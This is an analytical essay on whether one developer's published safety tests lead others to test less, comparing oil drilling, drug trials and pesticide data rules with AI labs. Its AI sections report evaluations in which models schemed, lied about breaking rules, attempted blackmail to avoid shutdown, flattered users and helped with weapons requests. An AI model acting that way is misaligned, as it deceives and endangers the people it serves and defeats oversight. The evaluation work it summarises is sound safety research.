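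Hodgson estimates that, despite the secrecy, companies behaved as if they saw 64 percent of rivals' results before publication. The estimate comes from comparing how companies reacted to their own wells and to their rivals'. Results could leak through shared staff, contractors and investors, and a successful well may look different from a failed one. Some companies could also have traded results.

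A rival's result was more useful the closer the well was. The government licensed the seabed in blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres. The chances of success on adjacent blocks had a correlation of 0.47, which fell almost to zero for blocks three apart. Companies reacted to rivals' wells up to three blocks away, but Hodgson could not detect a reaction to wells four to six blocks away. Companies were also more likely to explore a block when they held more of the blocks around it, because they could then use more of what they learned.

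Hodgson then simulated the industry under other conditions. If companies had drilled as though no rival would ever drill again, they would have explored about a year and a half earlier and raised the industry's surplus, its revenue minus its costs, by 52 percent. If they had seen every rival's result immediately but kept drilling as before, the surplus would have risen by 24 percent, because they would have wasted fewer wells on places that others knew to be poor. No regulator could arrange either situation, because the first would require companies to hold a false belief and the second would require them to ignore the extra reward for waiting.

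A longer confidentiality period makes companies wait less but drill more wells in the wrong places, and a shorter one does the reverse. In the simulations, cutting the period from the actual five years to zero reduced the number of exploration wells by about 2.5 percent but raised the number of blocks developed per well by 11.6 percent. On balance, this raised the surplus by 28 percent, after discounting later years. A period of seven and a half years was also better than five, but at ten years the losses from ill-informed drilling outweighed the gain from less waiting.

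The case for zero secrecy is weaker than it looks from the 28 percent figure alone. In another of Hodgson's simulations, companies see all of their rivals' results and adjust their drilling accordingly, which should be nearly the same as zero secrecy, yet the discounted surplus is about 12 percent below its actual level. That drop could be due to chance, but the gap between the two simulations is too large for that. The study is better evidence that secrecy involves a trade-off than that any particular secrecy period is best.

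### Failed drug trials

Waiting is more expensive for drug companies, because their patents run down in the meantime. They can still use a rival's result to decide whether to continue with a trial they have already begun. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed about 10,600 projects that entered phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. A project is one drug aimed at one disease. Companies ended 1.2 percent of active projects in an average quarter. In the two quarters after a rival's project failed, that rate changed as follows:

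| The rival's failed project | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No detectable change |

The effect disappeared when Krieger counted all three kinds of failure together, because failures with a different mechanism are far more common and hid the strong reaction to closely related failures. A study that averaged all AI developers' responses to all system cards could miss crowding out in the same way.

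A drug's failure can lead rival companies to stop testing similar drugs. In 2018 the drug company Incyte announced the failure of epacodastat, a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing epacodastat's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Companies relied less on rivals' results once they had good evidence of their own. Those with projects in phase III, the larger trials that follow phase II, did not react when a rival's project failed in phase II. Among companies with phase II projects, those that had started before the failed rival reacted at least as strongly as those that had started after it, which suggests that companies were not deliberately waiting for rivals' results. The reaction is still crowding out, because companies stopped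 testing when a rival's result made their own trial look less worthwhile.

This learning probably saved money. Krieger estimates that without it, companies would have run trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, a 3.7 percent increase that would have cost more than $2 billion. The data cannot show whether the companies were right to stop, and some of the abandoned drugs might have worked.

Some evidence also suggests that rivals' trials encourage companies to start their own. Projects with more than five rivals using the same mechanism were 24 percent more likely to end at any given time. Krieger attributes this to companies being more willing to start risky trials when they may learn early from rivals' results that they should stop. A crowded field could also attract weaker projects for other reasons, such as fashion.

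### What a skipped test means

In both industries, companies reacted to tests that resembled their own and largely ignored the rest. This suggests that one AI developer's published results are most likely to reduce another's testing when their models have similar training and safeguards, or are successive versions of one open model that different companies have adapted.

The long delays in the Gulf of Mexico are a poor guide to how long AI labs would wait. Oil companies could wait for years because waiting cost them about 1 percent a quarter. A lab that postpones a release may lose customers and its technical lead, so it is closer to the drug companies, or to an impatient driller who goes first instead of waiting for a rival's results.

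However, a lab that skips a test can often release the model anyway. An oil company can't produce oil without drilling, and a drug company that ends its trial gives up the product. A lab that relies too much on a rival's reassuring result may therefore expose the public to a dangerous model that nobody has properly tested, whereas a driller that reads too much into a neighbour's dry well will probably just miss some oil.

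### Delaying news of a hazard

Delayed publication would reward labs for testing, as it did oil companies, but keeping results secret could endanger other people. Suppose a $1 million test uncovers a jailbreak that also works on three rivals' models, and that misuse of each model costs the public $500,000 a month until its developer fixes the problem. One month of secrecy then does $1.5 million of damage, more than the test cost. It would be cheaper for the public to pay for the test and publish the result at once. These figures are invented, but the damage from a serious flaw could be much larger.

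Hodgson's estimates count only the revenue and costs of exploration, so they leave out this kind of loss. They also concern oil fields that remain valuable for decades. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and published the system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Results kept secret for five years would stay hidden through several generations of models, and even six months of secrecy could cover much of the time a model is widely used.

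Delaying publication is easier to defend when the result is reassuring. The delay leaves nobody exposed to a known danger, and while it lasts, rivals can't use the result as an excuse to skip their own tests. But if a rule required labs to publish bad results immediately and let them hold back good ones, rivals who knew that a test had taken place would take silence as good news. Krieger makes this point about drug trials, where failures are hard to hide and silence can be encouraging.

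Another compromise, based on drug trials, is to release the warning before the details. Independent monitoring boards review interim results and can stop a trial that looks unsafe. Companies usually announce when they end a project, but may publish the full results years later or not at all. An AI developer could likewise warn affected companies and the authorities at once, and publish its full methods and results later.

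This would protect the public better than complete secrecy, but it would restore only part of the reward for testing, because even the short announcement that a similar drug had failed doubled the rate at which companies abandoned their own. Such an announcement could also mislead them. Without the detailed results, a company may not know whether a rival's drug was unsafe because of the mechanism the two drugs share or because of a side effect peculiar to the rival's drug. A lab that hears only that a competitor's safeguard has failed would have the same difficulty, and might make the wrong repair or none. A useful warning therefore has to contain much of what the tester learned. If it has to go out immediately, the tester's reward must come from something other than secrecy, such as the payments pesticide makers owe one another for data.

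## Pesticides and industrial chemicals: rules on testing and paying for data

In the United States, a company that copies a competitor's pesticide can rely on the competitor's safety tests when it applies to sell its own version, but it usually has to pay for them. This rule is part of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), which Congress passed in 1947 and rewrote in the 1970s. The first company to sell a pesticide can't wait for someone else to test it, because original applicants must carry out tests before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will register a product (Bergeson and Hutton, 2005, *FIFRA—Chemical Testing Issues*).

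### Exclusive use, then payment

For ten years after EPA first registers a pesticide, the agency can't use the original company's data to support anyone else's application without that company's permission. According to EPA's *Exclusive Use Questions* (2014), this exclusive-use right covers data submitted for a new active ingredient or a new use. Without permission, a competitor that wants to enter the market sooner has to run its own tests. The original company can extend the period by up to three years by registering the product for additional minor uses, such as crops grown on a small scale. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021), each extra year requires three minor uses.

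After exclusive use ends, a competitor can rely on the data without permission if it offers to pay. The obligation to pay ends 15 years after the original company submitted the data. If a company submitted its studies in 2008 and EPA registered the product in 2010, competitors would need permission until 2020, would owe payment until 2023, and could then use the studies for free.

Unlike delayed publication, this system doesn't depend on secrecy. Since 1978, FIFRA has let members of the public obtain safety data on registered pesticides. Exceptions include details of manufacturing processes and requests made on behalf of multinational pesticide producers. A competitor may therefore know what a study found and still be unable to use the study in an application.

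EPA can also demand new studies of a pesticide that several companies already sell. The companies can run the studies together and split the cost, and EPA can suspend a company's registration if the company doesn't contribute. A company therefore saves little by waiting for the others to act.

### Who sets the price

Congress originally left EPA to decide what a company should pay a competitor for using the other's data if the two couldn't agree. The 1978 amendments replaced this with binding arbitration, which either company can start. Courts can overturn an award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. The companies split the arbitrator's fee equally. Under *7 USC 136a*, a company that refuses to take part loses its right to payment for its data.

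The statute contains no formula for the price. The law firm Taft, in *Think Before You Cite*, warns that a company may therefore rely on a study without knowing what it will eventually owe. Suppose the original tests cost $10 million and a newcomer expects a tenth of the market. The newcomer would owe $5 million under an equal split and $1 million under a split by market share. The original company might ask for more than either, because the data let the newcomer start selling years earlier. In a 1983 dispute between two chemical companies, Stauffer and PPG, the arbitrators awarded Stauffer half of its proven testing costs plus a royalty on PPG's sales until 1992.

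A low price for test data probably wouldn't stop the first company from testing a pesticide it wants to sell, since FIFRA requires the tests. But it could make new pesticides less profitable to develop, and companies might then bring fewer of them to market. The payments therefore mainly protect the incentive to develop products.

### Monsanto and Union Carbide

Pesticide companies repeatedly challenged these rules in court, as Safir and Reagan (1984) recount in *Data Use and Compensation Under FIFRA*. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on the data it gave EPA, argued that the government was taking its property by letting competitors use them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that such data could be property if state law treated them as trade secrets. But it found no taking of data submitted after the 1978 rules came into force, because companies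 knew the conditions when they applied to sell their products. Companies that submitted data between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to protect trade secrets, might have a claim for compensation from the government, but the Court did not consider that a reason to block the law.

Monsanto also argued that it would have done its research even if FIFRA had not existed. The Department of Justice replied in its brief that, without FIFRA, competitors could have sold copies of Monsanto's unpatented products without repeating any of the work. Monsanto could charge competitors for its data largely because the law required them to have such data. The case's most important lesson for AI is that a right to payment for safety tests is worth little if competitors can do without the tests.

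A year later, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985), several companies challenged the arbitration system. They argued that the Constitution reserved disputes over payment for federal courts, and that Congress could not hand them to arbitrators with so little judicial review. The Court held that Congress could choose a quick way to settle these disputes because the right to payment existed only under a federal licensing scheme.

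### Joint registration in Europe

The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, requires companies to share data. Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year has to register it, and companies with the same substance register jointly, with one submitting the main hazard data for all of them. A newcomer may not repeat an existing test on vertebrate animals, so it has to ask the earlier registrants for the results. The companies must divide the costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way, and if they can't agree, they split them equally by default. Twelve years after a study is submitted, other registrants can use it for free.

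REACH has no equivalent of FIFRA's exclusive use, so the first company to test a substance can recover part of the cost but can't use its ownership of the data to keep competitors out of the market. Companies still couldn't put off testing indefinitely, because substances already on the market had registration deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018. By the 2018 deadline, about 13,600 companies had filed some 88,000 registrations for 21,500 substances, or roughly four per substance.

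Sharing was expensive to organise. A study for the European Commission estimated that the first deadline alone cost industry about €2.1 billion. The Commission had predicted direct costs of €2.3 billion over 11 years. These totals include fees, staff time and tests, so they don't show how much companies spent negotiating with one another. Many newcomers, especially small ones, complained that they couldn't see what they were paying for. After the first two deadlines, the Commission concluded that data sharing had fallen short of expectations. Its 2016 rules require registrants to itemise their costs, separate testing costs from administrative ones, and plan for refunds when more companies join. Newcomers have to pay only for the data they need.

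If negotiations fail, a newcomer can ask the European Chemicals Agency for permission to rely on the tests. The agency examines whether each side made every effort to agree, and it can grant permission in return for a share of the cost. National courts settle disputes over the amount.

With joint registration, a mistake in one set of tests also affects every company that relies on it. REACH reduces this risk a little by letting a company submit its own data if it disagrees with the group's choice of studies. An AI testing scheme with a single shared set of results would have the same weakness, and labs would need a way to opt out of tests they considered unsound.

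### A duty to report without a duty to test

Industrial chemicals in the United States fall under a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. Until Congress reformed it in 2016, a company that learned that one of its chemicals presented a substantial risk had to tell EPA immediately, but it rarely had to investigate whether its chemicals were risky. It also had to notify EPA before making a new chemical and submit any safety data it had, but it could file the notice without any.

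EPA could order tests, but only through lengthy rulemaking. It first had to show that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced a lot of it and exposure could be substantial. Evidence of risk was hard to find without tests. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. Only about 15 percent of companies' notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data.

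A company that did investigate could create legal trouble for itself. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over allegations that it had failed to report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The evidence included a 1981 blood test that indicated PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. If DuPont had never tested its workers' blood, it would have had no such result to report.

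This does not prove that the reporting duty caused the lack of testing. Tests cost money, and most of the harm from an industrial chemical may fall on workers and neighbours, so companies might have tested just as little if they could have kept their results secret. The 2016 reform addressed the lack of testing by allowing EPA to order tests without a rulemaking and requiring it to decide on the safety of each new chemical before a company can make it.

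### Why mandatory disclosure can reduce testing

Economic theory suggests that a duty to disclose can discourage testing even if a company has no rivals. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) concludes that a seller will test its product and disclose the result unless the law requires disclosure. This is because of what buyers infer when a company publishes nothing.

Suppose 100 companies each sell a different chemical. Twenty of the chemicals are hazardous, but nobody knows which. A safe one is worth $10 million to its buyers. A hazardous one is just as useful but does its buyers $15 million of harm, so they would never knowingly buy it. It also does $10 million of harm to people living nearby. Buyers of an untested chemical allow for a one-in-five chance of losing $15 million, so they pay $7 million. A reliable test costs $2 million.

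If disclosure is mandatory, buyers know that a silent company hasn't tested, and they pay it $7 million. A company that tests has an 80 percent chance of selling its chemical for $10 million and a 20 percent chance of selling nothing. That averages $8 million, or $6 million after the cost of the test. This is less than the $7 million it would get without testing, so no company tests, and all 20 hazardous chemicals go on sale.

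If disclosure is voluntary, a company can test, publish a good result and hide a bad one. If buyers still paid $7 million to a company that published nothing, this would earn it $7.4 million on average, more than it would earn without testing. But buyers realise this and start to treat silence as a sign of danger. A silent company then sells nothing, so every company tests and the hazardous chemicals disappear from the market. The companies earn $6 million each, less than they would under mandatory disclosure, but any company that stopped testing would lose its sales. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), which models a firm that sells such tests, describes sellers in this position as trapped by the market's expectations.

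This works only if buyers know that a company could have tested. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, consider companies whose testing costs differ, some of whom never learn how risky their products are. Suppose reliable tests exist for only 50 of the chemicals, and buyers can't tell which 50. Under voluntary disclosure, 40 companies publish good results, while the ten with bad results stay silent, as do the 50 that could not test. A silent company's chemical has a one-in-three chance of being hazardous, and buyers will still pay $5 million for it. The companies have spent $100 million on tests, and every hazardous chemical is still on sale.

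| Rule | Tests exist for all 100 chemicals | Tests exist for only 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 100 tests, no hazardous chemicals sold, net benefit $600 million | 50 tests, 20 hazardous chemicals sold, net benefit $400 million |
| Mandatory disclosure | No tests, 20 hazardous chemicals sold, net benefit $500 million | No tests, 20 hazardous chemicals sold, net benefit $500 million |
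| Mandatory disclosure and a duty to test where possible | 100 tests, no hazardous chemicals sold, net benefit $600 million | 50 tests, 10 hazardous chemicals sold, net benefit $550 million |

The net benefit is what the chemicals are worth to buyers, minus all the harm and the cost of testing. Voluntary disclosure produces a higher net benefit than mandatory disclosure in one column and a lower one in the other. Polinsky and Shavell also find that either rule can be better, and they could not identify a simple condition that determines which. In their model, voluntary disclosure can help even when companies hide bad results, because good results attract buyers who would have refused an untested product.

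Less testing is not always worse. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that companies have too much reason to investigate when disclosure is voluntary, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. In the example, companies are also right not to test if the chemicals do not harm neighbours, because each $2 million test then prevents an average loss of only $1 million.

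The disagreement is largely about who benefits from a test. If the seller captures its full value, mandatory disclosure need not cause a problem. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, the seller captures only half, because buyers keep some of the gain from better information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that the case for mandatory disclosure weakens if sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate. Both conditions probably apply to AI developers, who would share the benefits of a test with the public and already know their models better than customers do.

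Liability could give companies a reason to test under either disclosure rule. If a company in the example had to pay for all $25 million of harm from a hazardous chemical, it would earn an average of $5 million without a test and $6 million with one, whether or not it had to publish the result. If it had to compensate only its buyers, it would earn $7 million without a test and would again not test. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, also find that companies may gather too little information when they are not fully liable. An AI developer bankrupted by a catastrophe would not pay for all the harm either, so it too may test too little.

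Stricter enforcement of a disclosure rule does not solve the problem either. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a company that risks a fine if it hides what it finds. Stricter enforcement makes the company less likely to report selectively, but also less likely to look for information at all.

These papers describe incentives, and there is little evidence that real companies avoid tests for this reason. In a related study of medical devices, *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation fell by 17 percent in markets affected by a large disclosure of negative information about devices. Most of the fall came from companies reacting to news about competitors' products rather than losing the ability to hide news about their own. New devices were also safer and of higher quality. The study measured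 innovation, not testing, but it is a reason not to assume that fear of disclosure matters more than what companies learn from their rivals.

### What would carry over to AI

Letting a company pay to rely on another company's data works for pesticides because a generic product contains the same active ingredient as the original, so the original company's toxicity tests apply to both. Test results for one lab's AI model don't apply to another lab's model in the same way, so a regulator that let a lab pay for another lab's results instead of testing its own model could approve a dangerous one.

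REACH's rules for chemicals that are similar but not identical are a closer parallel. A company may predict one substance's hazards from tests on another if it can justify the comparison, and the European Chemicals Agency has often rejected such justifications. The EU's AI code also allows developers to rely on another company's model under certain conditions. The comparison would be harder to justify for AI, because a small change in training can weaken a model's safeguards, and AI models have no equivalent of a chemical formula to show whether two of them are alike.

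Payment could work better where several companies sell products based on the same unmodified model, or where labs share test methods. If five labs each needed a $2 million set of secret cyber challenges, they could share one set for $400,000 each and run it on their own models. That would reward work on new tests, where free-riding is most likely. But a lab could borrow an idea from a competitor's system card without anyone noticing, whereas a pesticide company has to list the studies it relies on. Labs could also decline to buy the tests unless they were required to run them.

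A duty to test also requires a regulator to decide which tests count. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules under which bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. Regulators have time to correct such gaps when the product hardly changes. AI developers release new models every few months, so a fixed list of tests could soon miss the most serious dangers. If developers also had to disclose anything else they found, they would have little reason to look beyond the list.

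## Published test results: what one lab learns about its own model from another's

Unlike a pesticide company, an AI lab can often sell its product without any test results for a particular danger, so it might skip its own test after seeing a reassuring result in a rival's system card. Whether it does depends on what the test and the safeguard cost, how dangerous the lab thought its model was before seeing that result, and how similar the two models are.

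### When a rival's result changes the decision

Suppose a lab believes that its new model is hazardous with probability p. If the model is hazardous and the lab does nothing, the lab loses L = $100 million. A mitigation that removes the hazard costs M = $15 million, and a test that always gives the right answer costs T = $5 million.

Without a test, the lab pays pL on average or M, whichever is less. With one, it pays for the mitigation only if the model proves hazardous. The value of the test is therefore:

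min(pL, M) − p × min(L, M)

If p is 10 percent, without a test the lab would release the model and expect to lose $10 million. With a test it expects to spend $1.5 million on mitigation, so the test is worth $8.5 million, which is more than it costs. The test is worth only $1.7 million if p is 2 percent, and $3 million if p is 80 percent. Testing pays when p is between about 6 and 67 percent. Below that range the lab releases the model without testing it, and above that range it adds the mitigation without testing the model first.

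Now a rival publishes the result of the same test on its own model. With probability s the two models share the same status, perhaps because their training was similar. Otherwise the rival's result has no bearing on the lab's model. A clean result lowers the lab's estimate to (1 − s)p, and an alarming one raises it to s + (1 − s)p. What the lab does next depends on where it started:

| Lab's first estimate | After a rival's clean result | After a rival's alarming result |
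|---|---|---|
| 5% (would release untested) | Still releases untested | Starts testing if s is between about 0.01 and 0.65; above that, mitigates untested |
| 20% (would test) | Stops testing and releases if s is above about 0.71 | Stops testing and mitigates if s is above about 0.58 |
| 80% (would mitigate untested) | Starts testing if s is between about 0.17 and 0.93; above that, releases untested | Still mitigates untested |

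Published results can therefore lead another lab to test or to skip testing, and both good and bad news can have either effect. A clean result stops the lab that starts at 20 percent from testing only if the two models strongly resemble each other. In this example, s is also the correlation between the two models' statuses. For comparison, the chances of finding oil on adjacent blocks of the North Sea had a correlation of only 0.47. The lab that starts at 5 percent reacts to a much weaker resemblance, but only because it was already close to the point where testing is worthwhile. Real tests can also miss dangers, so a clean result should lower a lab's estimate by less than it does in this example.

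Unlike a published result, a published test method can lower the cost of testing. If a rival's method cuts that cost from $5 million to $2 million, testing is worth the cost for any p between about 2 and 87 percent, so some labs start testing and none stops.

Relying on a rival's result saves a lab less than the price of the test. If s is 0.75 and the rival publishes nothing, the lab at 20 percent would test and spend an average of $8 million, with $5 million going to the test and $3 million to mitigation. If the rival publishes, the lab doesn't test, whatever the result. Four times out of five the result is clean, the lab's estimate falls to 5 percent, and it releases the model with an expected loss of $5 million. Otherwise its estimate rises to 80 percent and it pays $15 million for mitigation. The average across both outcomes is $7 million, so the rival's result saves the lab $1 million.

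The public could lose far more than that. Suppose a hazardous model would also do $900 million of harm to the public, which the lab's own test would have prevented. If the lab relies on its rival's result instead, the public's expected loss is $36 million. This loss requires both free-riding and harm to outsiders, because the lab would have tested if it had no rival's result to rely on, and would have tested even after seeing a clean result if it had to pay for all of the harm.

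If the lab bears only L = $10 million of the harm, the test is worth nothing to it at any p, so it never tests, whatever its rivals publish. A regulator who compared its sparse system card with a competitor's detailed one might still mistake this for free-riding.

A lab can also misjudge how closely its model resembles a rival's. If the lab at 20 percent believes that s is 0.75 when it is 0.3, it will release its model after the rival's clean result, thinking the expected loss is $5 million. The expected loss is actually $14 million, about twice what testing would have cost.

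### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They released their findings at the same time in August (Techzine, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, 2025). Both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to keep them from interfering with the tests.

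OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models. Two of these, o3 and o4-mini, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were not, and the Claude models could run with or without this reasoning. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, partly because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's.

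In one group of tests, OpenAI checked models for scheming, which here means breaking a rule to reach a goal or lying about it afterwards. In one scenario, an AI agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task where the tool would give a far better result. OpenAI ran 13 such scenarios 100 times each on every model. It found "almost no difference between providers", even though it had designed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own smaller models.

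The differences within each company were larger. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least overall, while o4-mini and Opus 4, both using reasoning, did worse. Opus 4 did better with reasoning switched off. Someone who knew only o3's good result would have guessed poorly about o4-mini, although the same company built both.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The reasoning models and both Claude models resisted most attempts, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more often. Claude's scores were somewhat lower than those of o3 and o4-mini, but after reading the answers, OpenAI's staff attributed most of this gap to the automatic grader, which tended to mark a tactful refusal as a failure. A competitor who saw only the scores would have thought the Claude models less resistant than they were.

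Models with similar scores also failed in different ways. In another test, each model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off and o3 did best, but Sonnet 4 was more likely to accept a user's claim that the tutoring rules had changed, while o3 was more likely to give in to an appeal to authority or kindness, such as a request to help a blind learner. If either company had copied the other's repair, it might have addressed a weakness that its own model didn't have.

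Anthropic's tests found a wider gap between models. According to an online summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request.

Every model Anthropic tested sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down when the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong motive. All were also sycophantic at times, and some went along with a simulated user's delusions. Anthropic relied heavily on its own Claude models to score the answers, which could have biased the comparison, and its software may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

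In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on an Anthropic study of 16 models from several developers, including Google, Meta and xAI. In scenarios that left them few other options, models from most of these companies frequently resorted to blackmail. Because the failure was so common, a developer that read about it in a rival's model would have had good reason to test its own.

A rival's good result is a less reliable guide to a lab's own model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of whether models would try to persuade people to do terrible things. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried when the topic was plainly harmful. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including on mass murder and torture. If Google had skipped this test because its two main competitors had passed, it would have been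 badly wrong about its own model. Google's previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also a poor guide, because it had complied only 35 percent of the time on the same topics.

So s varies by behavior, even for the same pair of models. It seems to be high for blackmail in contrived scenarios and low for willingness to help with harmful requests, which depends more on each company's training choices. These few tests covered only a few models and were designed to provoke failures, so they can't supply a value for the formula. But they suggest that relying on a rival's clean result is riskier for a developer than acting on an alarming one.

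### What the companies did next

OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5, which it launched earlier that August, was less sycophantic than its predecessors and better at resisting misuse. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's tests changed anything. Anthropic ran them in June and July, so OpenAI had little time to act on them before the launch. OpenAI also described the findings as broadly in line with what it was already working on.

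OpenAI seems to have learned more about how to test models. It valued Anthropic's scenarios on subjects it had paid less attention to, such as whistleblowing, and concluded that standard testing software would make future exchanges easier. In May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which advises outsiders on designing valid tests of advanced models. Other labs can use that advice whatever their own models are like.

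Anthropic also shared its methods. It released materials from the exercise and later introduced Petri on its *Alignment Science Blog*, a free tool in which AI agents build test environments for other models. A smaller developer that uses Petri instead of writing its own software free-rides on Anthropic's work, but it may well run tests that it could not otherwise have afforded.

Anthropic did not treat OpenAI's results as a substitute for examining its own models either. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) assessed whether the models Anthropic had in use that summer might act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed their work. Anthropic also kept testing for blackmail. In a 2026 follow-up, it mentioned that it had reported substantial progress on the original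 scenarios in later system cards.

None of these accounts mentions a test that either company dropped because the other had run it. But a company would have little reason to announce that it had dropped a test, and one exchange between two safety-minded labs is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The arrangement was also fragile, as Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The companies described the dispute as unrelated to the tests.

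Published comparisons can affect a developer's sales as well as its knowledge. VentureBeat reported that the two companies expected the results to help business customers choose between models. If customers care about a poor result, the developer that gets one has a reason to fix the problem and test again to show that the fix worked. This would be a form of crowding in that the example above leaves out, because the lab there cares only about whether its model is hazardous.

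### Findings that get no public response

If developers rarely act on findings about their own models, they are unlikely to react much to findings about a competitor's. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the largest attempt described here to measure how companies respond. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They classed 211 as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

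Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, Casper and his colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a change, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and said that the finding had prompted it. Some form of government policy response followed 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

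The 86 percent is probably higher than the share of findings that companies ignored. A company might fix a flaw without saying so, because an announcement could help attackers or embarrass the company. It might also have been working on the problem already. This is hard to judge. OpenAI's account of the 2025 exchange, for example, listed improvements in the areas Anthropic had criticised but did not say that Anthropic's findings had caused them.

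The study also measured safeguards rather than testing, so it can't show whether one lab's results lead another to test less. It does raise doubt about how much test results are worth to developers. In the example with L = $10 million, the lab ignores every finding, whether its own or anybody else's. A real company in that position would leave a record much like the one Casper and his colleagues found, but so would a company that fixed everything without announcing it.

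### How much the main developers test

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded them. One set of grades covers risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for people who find flaws.

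| Company | Grade for risk assessment | What reviewers noted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | Broadest coverage of risks |
| Anthropic | C+ | Strong tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research; no independent audit |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Less detailed reporting; no formal audit |
| Meta | D+ | More internal and outside tests than before, but none for manipulation |
| xAI | D− | No data on the ability to do AI research; weak efforts to bring out a model's full abilities |
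| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F | Little or nothing to assess |

Three companies test a good deal and publish much of it, while most of the others appear to test very little. Free-riding could explain this gap, but the three leaders' behavior is evidence against it. They have the most to learn from one another, because their models have similar abilities and they publish the most. If reading a rival's results were enough to stop a lab from testing, the effect should be strongest among them, yet all three still test and have the same grade. They might test even more if they couldn't see each other's results, but we can't tell from the grades.

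The grades also depend on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute could not check most of the companies' claims about themselves, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return its survey, so some of them may run tests that the panel did not know about.

System cards also leave out some details of the tests they report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares which details of chemical and biological tests were included in, and omitted from, the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Such omissions may preserve a competitor's incentive to test, but they also make the method harder to copy.

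The GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026 shows that OpenAI still ran its own chemical and biological tests, even though competitors had been publishing results from such tests since at least the spring of 2025.

In the first half of 2026, none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the panel assessed. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost no company had a fully independent review of its safety tests, and several paid their outside testers. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of the model, and it completed that testing after its staff were already using the model widely.

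Labs might skip uplift trials because each is waiting for another to go first, as the oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico did. But the trials require many volunteers and take a long time, so labs might skip them even without competitors. Waiting would also be less useful to labs than it was to the oil companies, because an uplift trial measures how much one particular model helps people.

### Other reasons for thin testing

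None of the studies above identifies free-riding as the reason a developer tests too little, and each pattern they describe has at least one other explanation.

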